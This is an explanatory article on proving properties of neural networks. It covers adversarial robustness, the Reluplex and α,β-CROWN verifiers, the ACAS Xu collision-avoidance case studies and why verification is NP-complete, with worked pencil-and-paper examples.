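# What can be proved about the robustness and performance of neural networks, and how far the proofs can be relied on

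## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically how it behaves on every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. Ordinary testing counts errors only on a sample of inputs. Neural network verification grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction in a short program that computes factorials, then combined these facts into a proof that the program always stops with the right answer. Most proofs about neural networks are built the same way, one operation at a time.

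### A network as a formula

In a feedforward network, the input passes once through a fixed sequence of layers. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input x into f(Ax + b). Computing Ax + b, loosely called the linear part, takes only multiplication by constants and addition. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each number separately. It turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. Its input z is called the pre-activation. Convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, fit the same description, with many weights equal to zero and many of the rest sharing a value.

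Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and it is piecewise linear. If we know whether each ReLU's pre-activation is positive or negative, we know whether that ReLU passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, and the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The space of inputs therefore splits into regions, with one linear formula in each. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ regions, one for each on-off pattern. For 50 ReLUs that is already about 10¹⁵, and a small classifier of handwritten digits can have several thousand ReLUs.

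Bollig gives two tiny networks of the same shape, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. The weights of one are hand-picked, and it computes

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The last two terms always add up to x2, so the result is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The other network has weights typical of training, such as 0.33 and −1.03, and its purpose is much harder to see from them. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). A tester with those three results would probably conclude that it also computes the maximum, with a small error.

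That conclusion is badly wrong for negative inputs. The final layer of this network multiplies the three ReLU outputs by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and adds 0.07. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the network's output is at least 0.07 for every pair of real numbers. On (−5, −5) it returns exactly 0.07, but the maximum is −5. This short argument is a proof about a network because it shows that a statement holds for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

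### Small changes to an input

Much of the interest in such proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They found that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image by an amount people can hardly see. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples and made them for every network and every sample they studied.

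In one comparison, Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. When they added random noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes crafted by optimisation, about a sixteenth of the size, reduced accuracy to 0%. The researchers described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. If that is right, testing many samples of random noise is a poor way to look for them.

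The property that rules them out is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of x. The set of those inputs is the perturbation ball. Its shape depends on how one measures distance, and two measures dominate:

- In the ℓ∞ distance, only the largest single change counts. With ε = 0.1, every pixel may move by up to 0.1, all of them at the same time.
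- In the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary Euclidean one, the squares of all the changes add up, and the distance is the square root of the sum.

The same ε allows very different changes in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2. A robustness result that gives ε without naming the distance is close to meaningless.

A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin over a competing class is the predicted class's score minus the competitor's, and the network is robust on the ball exactly when every margin stays positive there. Proving robustness therefore means showing that the smallest margin on the ball is positive. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) explains that a lower bound on this smallest margin is enough. If the bound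 is positive, the network is robust on the ball.

### An example small enough for pencil and paper

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = 2.5 − h1 − h2

The hidden layer comes from a worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), but the margin m is simpler than the one used there. The task is to prove that m is positive on the whole square of allowed inputs. This square is the ℓ∞ perturbation ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), so this is a local robustness problem with a single competing class.

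The margin m is 2.5 at the centre, 0.5 at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 2.5 at the other two corners. These five positive margins don't rule out a negative one elsewhere in the square. The true minimum over the square is 0.5, so the statement is true, and a method that fails to prove it fails only because its bounds are too loose. With two inputs one could also check this by plotting the function, but that isn't possible with 784.

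### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. A common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input step by step in the direction that worsens the network's answer fastest, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation ball. If the attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the adversarial example by running the network on it. If the attack fails, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the search missed one, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

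Testing every input in the ball is infeasible. For an MNIST digit with 256 brightness levels and ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, each pixel has at least 26 permitted values, so a single ball contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how often attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. For some small MNIST classifiers, its program either proved robustness or found an adversarial example for every test image, which gave the true error rate under attack. For one classifier at ε = 0.1, the error rate measured with PGD was 4.11%, close to the true rate of 4.38%. For a classifier of the same design at ε = 0.4, PGD gave 39.22% and the true rate was 48.98%, so nearly one test image in ten survived the attack without being robust.

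That second classifier illustrates the two numbers that papers in this field report. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks someone tried; here it was 60.78%. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that someone has proved robust at the stated ε; the best earlier proof method gave 37.51%. The true figure, 51.02%, must lie between them, because a missed adversarial example can only make the empirical number too high and a missed proof can only make the certified number too low. Both measures require correct classification because a network that outputs "3" for every image is perfectly robust at any ε.

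Empirical robust accuracy also drops whenever someone invents a better attack. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) presented one that lowered the robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier by more than 22 percentage points compared with a strong version of PGD. Measuring the error rate separately for each attack can also overstate robustness. If ten attacks each fool the network on a different tenth of the images, the error rate for each attack is 10%, but no image withstands all ten. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

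One way to catch an attack that is too weak, proposed in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), is to alter the defence so that it certainly has adversarial examples and then run the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its earlier failure was not evidence of robustness. Even an attack that passes this test cannot prove that a defence is robust. Proofs have so far required limiting the network's size or accepting worse performance. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

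### Specifications and verifiers

Robustness is one of the properties one might want to prove. Such properties can be written as specifications. A specification requires the network's output to meet a postcondition for every input that meets a precondition. For local robustness, the precondition is "lies in this ball" and the postcondition is "has this class". Albarghouthi and Bollig give many other examples. A model of house prices should not lower its estimate when the floor area goes up. A loan decision should stay the same if only the applicant's gender changes. A small, fast network should agree with the large one it replaces.

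The last two compare two runs or two networks, and the field's standard file format long could not express such comparisons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the format, released that year, that allows several networks in one specification.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to settle whether the specification holds. It can give three answers: proved, violated (together with a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition), or unknown. A verifier's statement that it has proved the property is a certificate. Two words describe how good a verifier is:

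- A verifier is **sound** if it never reports a false property as proved.
- A verifier is **complete** if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, though useless. Completeness takes a lot of computation, but it is possible for ReLU networks. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any specification made up of linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not", and quantifiers such as "for every". The proof rewrites each ReLU with pre-activation z and output y as the statement that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The network then becomes one logical formula about real numbers, and mathematicians have known for decades how to decide such formulas.

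The theorem does not guarantee an answer in a reasonable time. Deciding even local robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in practice the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. With the time limits people set, a complete verifier also returns "unknown" on hard questions and, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, behaves like an incomplete one.

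The rules of the yearly competition show how the field weighs these failings. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample, and if the counterexample is valid, the tool that reported a proof was wrong. Proofs cannot be checked as quickly. If a verifier wrongly reports "proved" and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error can easily go unnoticed.

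### Three layers of a guarantee

When somebody says that a network "is provably robust", the sentence bundles together three claims that can fail separately.

A proof about a neural network rests on a theorem about a method. For the small network above, the theorem might say that if a procedure returns a positive number, then m is positive everywhere on the square. Such theorems are ordinary mathematics that people can check on paper. Some guarantee their conclusion only with high probability. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) distinguishes the deterministic certificates that verifiers give from the probabilistic ones given by randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to the input.

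A program then applies the method to a particular network. The program may contain bugs, it usually assumes exact real arithmetic while the network rounds its numbers, and someone has to give it the right file. Suppose the file contains the constant 2.5 from the example, but the network in use has 1.5 instead. The theorem still holds and the program has worked correctly, but the margin of the network in use is −0.5 at (1, 1).

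Finally, no theorem can establish that the specification captures what people want. People want an animal classifier to label dogs as dogs, but nobody can write that down as a formula, and Bollig remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. So people prove a related property that they can write down. Robustness in a small ball is the most popular choice because it makes sense for almost any classifier. Some researchers, including Albarghouthi, consider specification harder than verification, which is understandable because even a fast verifier checks only the property it is given.

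Anyone who reads that a network has a proved property can therefore ask exactly what the researchers proved, for which network and which inputs, what the proof assumes, and what has happened to the result since.

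## Ten safety properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A popular test case in the field is a set of 45 small networks that tell an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid hitting another aircraft. They come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. This is the version for unmanned aircraft of a planned successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry today.

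The designers of ACAS Xu worked out the best advice in advance for a huge grid of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table is too big for the computers on aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw data at hundreds of gigabytes. Even thinned out by a factor of about 180, the table takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take less than 3 MB.

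Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ in which the intruder lies, the intruder's heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Both angles are relative to the heading of the ownship, the aircraft that carries the system. The five outputs are scores for five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas a typical classifier picks the highest. Between the inputs and outputs, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all.

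The system selects one of the 45 networks based on two further quantities, the previous advisory (five options) and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds).

### What the properties say

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. The prototype's developers had already tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Three of the properties, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, are:

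- Property 1: if the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold. Formally, if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, the ownship's speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score is at most 1,500.
- Property 3: if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network advises some turn. Formally, if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, the ownship's speed is at least 980 and the intruder's is at least 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
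- Property 8: if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". The property covers intruders at any distance up to 60,760 feet that are behind the ownship and flying in roughly the same direction, with both speeds between 600 and 1,200.

For scale, 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h. These input sets were chosen because they mean something to a pilot, rather than as perturbation balls around a test example, and some are very large. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, covers every distance, angle and speed the network accepts.

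### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Reluplex proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. For property 1, a counterexample would be an input in the given range that produces a score above 1,500. The conditions that define it are all linear equations or bounds on variables, except for the ReLUs.

Without the ReLUs, the simplex method would be enough. Simplex is a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and bounds. It starts with a value for every variable, here 0. Whenever a variable lies outside its bounds, simplex moves it inside and adjusts the variables that depend on it. Sometimes it must first pivot, which means rearranging an equation so that a different variable stands alone on one side. If a variable is too small, and every variable that could raise it is already at its limit, there is no solution. For example,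 if a and b are both at most 1, then a + b can't be 3.

A crude way to handle the ReLUs is to run simplex on every combination of positive and negative pre-activations, which for 300 ReLUs could mean 2³⁰⁰ runs. Reluplex delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. It treats the pre-activation z and the output h of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows h ≠ ReLU(z). Once the bounds and linear equations are satisfied, it picks a ReLU for which h ≠ ReLU(z) and changes one variable to match the other. This may break another equation, which simplex then repairs.

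Katz and colleagues show this on a network with one input x, one output y and two ReLUs:

z1 = x, z2 = −x, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2), y = h1 + h2

This network computes the absolute value of x. Suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The search goes like this:

| Repair | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
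| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ h1 + h2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 ≠ ReLU(z1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z1 ≠ x |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z2 ≠ −x |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Five repairs lead to the input 0.5, and Reluplex never had to consider the two cases of a ReLU separately.

Repairs can repeat without reaching a solution, so Reluplex counts how often it has repaired each ReLU. At the fifth repair it splits the problem in two. In one branch z ≥ 0 and h = z, and in the other z ≤ 0 and h = 0, so this ReLU is linear in both. A split also narrows the range of other variables. If the new bounds imply that another ReLU's pre-activation is always positive, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which linear case applied to each of the rest.

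### Why the method is sound and complete

Reluplex reports a property as proved only if every branch ends in a contradiction. Suppose a counterexample exists. Pivoting only rearranges equations, so the counterexample still satisfies them. It also satisfies the narrower bounds, because these follow from the earlier bounds and the equations. A split covers both signs of z, so the counterexample belongs to at least one of the two branches, and that branch can't end in a contradiction. So if every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, and the method is sound. If Reluplex instead stops with values that satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU, the input it found is a real counterexample.

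Completeness follows from the limit on repairs. Once a ReLU has been repaired up to the limit, the algorithm splits on it, and after at most 300 splits along one branch no undecided ReLUs are left. The remaining problem is linear, and simplex solves it in finitely many steps if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule.

Both arguments assume exact arithmetic. But for speed, Katz and colleagues ran their program with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they acknowledge that the program's soundness is therefore not guaranteed.

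### Results in 2017 and now

General-purpose solvers could do very little with these networks. On eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each, the best of five such programs answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. For the ten properties, Katz and colleagues report these results:

| Property | Requirement | Outcome | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timeouts | 394,517 |
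| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 1 proved, 35 violated | 82,882 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 proved | 28,156 |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying away: some turn | 42 proved | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 19,355 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 proved | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timeout | – |
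| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or clear of conflict | 1 violated | 40,102 |
| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": strong left | 1 proved | 99,634 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network: clear of conflict | 1 proved | 19,944 |

That is about ten days of computing, not counting the runs that timed out. But Reluplex stayed far from the worst case of 300 nested splits. Its deepest search, for property 8, reached 69.

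The researchers responded differently to the two violated properties. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. For property 2, they kept the networks and dropped the property, because they decided that the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, was acceptable. If we accept that judgement, 35 of the 36 "failures" in the table are due to a fault in the specification rather than in the networks.

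They also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. Three were robust when each number in the input could change by up to 0.1. For the other two, Reluplex found adversarial examples at 0.05 and proved there were none at 0.025.

These properties have since become much easier to check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the task with 186 questions, since it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. The competition allowed 116 seconds per question. Three verifiers answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding it violated in 47. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition three verifiers again answered every question and got the same totals, although three of the other ten entrants gave at least one wrong answer.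 Property 7 is among the 186, so it is no longer unresolved, but the results tables list only totals and don't show whether it was proved or violated.

With that time limit, the whole set takes at most six hours. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since the competitors ran on cloud machines with 64 processor cores or a graphics card. But hardware alone can't explain why questions that Reluplex couldn't answer after days now take less than two minutes.

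### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a network and some linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any input satisfies them all. A verifier that looks for counterexamples has to solve this problem.

The proof translates a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and has four parts:

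- "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
- A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has the value 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has the value 0.
- The network adds up the values of the n clauses, and the specification asks for a total of n. The ReLU is essential here. Without it, a clause with three true terms would count three times and could make up for two false clauses.
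- Inputs such as 0.5 have to be excluded. One way is to compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x between 0 and 1. This equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The specification then asks for these values to add up to zero.

An input that satisfies the specification exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and through 3-SAT every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues made a mistake in their version of the last step, but the theorem is correct. Verification is also in NP because we can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once.

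So unless P = NP, no complete verifier can run in time polynomial in the size of the network in all cases. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which very few computer scientists believe.

The theorem doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The collision-avoidance networks have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, yet verifiers now check them in under two minutes per property. The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers.

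The 2025 competition included networks built from 3-SAT formulas in much this way, with up to 100 variables. Half of the 100 formulas had a solution. Three verifiers got all 100 right, so even these networks can be verified at that size. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Proofs are harder because they have to cover every case, while a lucky guess can find a counterexample.

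### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of the ten properties concerns a single evaluation of one network, which engineers call open loop, and none is about collisions. In flight, the system gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, the situation changes, and a second later the system gives another advisory, possibly from another of the 45 networks. Whether a collision occurs depends on this whole sequence, called the closed loop. Katz and colleagues named a proof that the advisories prevent collisions as a goal for later work.

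Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under assumptions that strongly favour the system. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. The model checks once per second for a collision, defined as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Real conditions are harsher, so a system that fails in this model is unlikely to be safe in reality.

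Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. This leaves only finitely many possible inputs, so one can run the network on each of them without reasoning about ReLUs. The rounding, or quantisation, changes the system slightly, but the method works for networks of any size and type.

The search then runs backwards from the collisions. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the advisory that leads to the collision. They kept these positions and repeated the step. If no positions are left, that set of collisions can't happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, it has found a complete flight path that ends in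 a collision.

It found some, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the ownship is slow and the intruder fast. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the turn doesn't prevent the collision. A larger range might fix that. In a more worrying encounter, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into the path, so the aircraft would have been safer without a collision-avoidance system.

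A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the angle θ jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

They tested only the networks and not the original table, so we don't know whether the table would have caused the same collisions.

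For comparison, they ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. When the initial altitudes differed, the average fell to 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million simulations. Simulation can therefore reveal that the system is unsafe, but it gives a misleading picture of the conditions in which collisions occur. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452.3 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 881.6 feet per second. With different initial altitudes, the speeds were 343.0 in simulation and 964.1 in the backward search.

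Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with only speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. It applies to the quantised system, so anyone relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft too, because the original networks could still behave differently between grid points. The result is also fragile, since they found a collision with the original networks when they lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

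### Why the proved properties did not prevent this

The proofs of the ten properties are compatible with the collisions, as property 3 shows. At the speeds it covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet away they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, that is far too late to keep them the required 500 feet apart, because even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. Property 3 is true of all 42 networks, but it does not help prevent the collision it describes.

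Property 3 also accepts any turn. A system that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" would satisfy it every second and fly roughly straight into the intruder. To rule this out, a specification has to relate what happens in one second to what happens in the next.

This can be done without following whole flights, by finding a set of safe states and proving that from every state in the set, the next state is also in it. The proof concerns a single step, but applying it repeatedly covers a flight of any length. Recent competitions include problems of this kind, in which the network, the physics and the safe set are combined into one large network that ordinary verifiers can take as input. In 2025 one verifier solved all 12 problems, and in 2026 three did. These are small control tasks with two to six state variables, and half of the proposed safe sets turned out to be wrong. For ACAS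 Xu, the hard part would be finding a suitable set.

Christensen and colleagues take a different approach to the same kind of system and accept that the network will sometimes be wrong. They run it on every grid point of the original table and store the points where it gives the wrong advisory in a small extra table, which the aircraft consults first. They tried this on two simplified open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the points right, and the network and extra table together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table in the horizontal case and more than ten times smaller in the vertical one.

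The network and extra table together are guaranteed to agree with the original table at the grid points. Between grid points, the guarantee holds only if the aircraft rounds its measurements to the grid, as in Bak and Tran's quantised system. If following the original table would ever lead to a collision, following the new system would too.

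## Proving an image classifier robust by bounding and splitting

The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, usually far more ReLUs, and a perturbation ball in which every pixel can change at once. Reluplex is much too slow for a problem of this size. Today's strongest verifiers start with a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, which is quick to compute but often too pessimistic. They split the problem into cases only where the bound is too low to prove robustness.

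The most successful of them is α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, and Ladner and colleagues report that it won again in 2026.

### Three attempts at the small example

The pencil-and-paper network from the first section is enough to show the method. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and

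h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), m = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

The task is to prove that m is always positive. Its true minimum is 0.5.

The crudest method, interval bounds, keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. Since x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, h1 lies between 0 and 2. The range for h2 is the same. Therefore m ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is loose because it combines h1 = 2, which happens only at (1, 1), with h2 = 2, which happens only at (1, −1).

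Linear bounds do better because they remember how each quantity depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. Since x1 is at most 1, m ≥ 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This bound is tighter but still negative.

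The last attempt splits on the sign of x1 + x2:

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. Since h2 is at most 2, m ≥ 0.5.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. The linear bound on h2 still gives only m ≥ −0.5, so this branch needs another split, on the sign of x1 − x2.
  - If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and m = 2.5 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5.
  - If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h1 + h2 = 2x1 and m = 2.5 − 2x1 ≥ 0.5.

Every point of the square belongs to at least one of these three final cases, so m ≥ 0.5 everywhere, which completes the proof. Checking every on-off pattern would have taken four cases. The difference is small here, but a large network can't be verified in practice unless a few good bounds cover almost all the patterns at once.

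### Bounding a deep network from the output backwards

For a general ReLU, suppose we know that the pre-activation z lies between l and u. The ReLU is stable if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0. It is then linear on the whole interval and costs no precision. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1, as used above. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives a similar pair of lines for the absolute value, and other activation functions have them too.

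The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a constant plus a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer. Where the weight is positive, it replaces the ReLU by its lower line, and where the weight is negative, by its upper line. Each replacement can only make the expression smaller, so the result is still a lower bound. Next the verifier writes the pre-activations in terms of the layer before and repeats the procedure, until only the inputs are left:

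m ≥ a1x1 + … + anxn + c.

The minimum of a linear function with coefficients a1, …, an over a ball is easy to calculate. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, it is the function's value at the centre minus ε(|a1| + … + |an|). For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the vector (a1, …, an) replaces the sum.

The lines depend on l and u, which the verifier finds by applying the same procedure to every pre-activation, layer by layer. This doesn't require splitting into cases, so the amount of computation grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the network. But errors build up, because loose bounds in an early layer widen the interval from l to u in the next, which makes more ReLUs unstable there and increases the gap between their two lines.

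### Better slopes

The small example needed only upper lines, so the slope α played no part in it. To see why it matters, take the quantity

q = h1 − (x1 + x2)/2,

which is never negative because it equals half the absolute value of x1 + x2. Replacing h1 by its lower line gives q ≥ (α − 1/2)(x1 + x2). Over the square, the minimum of the right-hand side is −1 if α is 0 or 1, but exactly 0 if α is 1/2.

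A fixed rule for choosing slopes can miss this. α,β-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable numbers (the α in its name) and improves them by gradient ascent, making small changes in whichever direction raises the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the program can stop adjusting at any time and the bound will still be true, although badly chosen slopes make it weaker.

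### Splitting, and what to do with the split

If the bound is still negative, branch and bound takes over. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a loop over a queue of subproblems, which at the start contains only the original problem:

1. Take a subproblem from the queue and compute a lower bound for it.
2. If the bound is positive, this subproblem is finished.
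3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU and put two new subproblems in the queue, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
4. When the queue is empty, the property holds.

As with Reluplex, the loop is sound because the two subproblems from each split together cover the original problem, and complete because fixing the sign of every ReLU's input leaves a linear problem. Verifiers usually run an attack such as PGD before bounding, since a single counterexample makes the bounding unnecessary.

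Splitting on a ReLU makes it linear in each branch and adds an inequality that the branch's inputs satisfy. Backward bounding uses the linear formula automatically, but it ignores the inequality because it minimizes over the whole ball. For example, q equals (x1 + x2)/2 in the branch x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The minimum of this formula over the square is −1, at (−1, −1), which is outside the branch.

The β in α,β-CROWN corrects this. The program picks a number β ≥ 0 and subtracts β(x1 + x2) from q. Inside the branch the subtracted term is never negative, so the result is still a lower bound on q:

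q ≥ (1/2 − β)(x1 + x2).

With β = 1/2, the bound is exactly 0. There is one such multiplier for every split, and gradient ascent adjusts them along with the slopes. Again, any β ≥ 0 is valid, so soundness doesn't depend on finding the best one. (As with Reluplex, all this assumes exact arithmetic.)

When the slopes are optimised, a bound can get worse after a split. Ren and colleagues point out that the optimiser may choose different slopes in the new subproblem, so the new relaxation need not lie inside the old one. The method is still sound, because the old bound remains valid in both branches. The bound also rarely gets worse. On the five networks they studied, it stayed the same or improved in between 96.6% and 99.9% of the steps from a problem to a subproblem.

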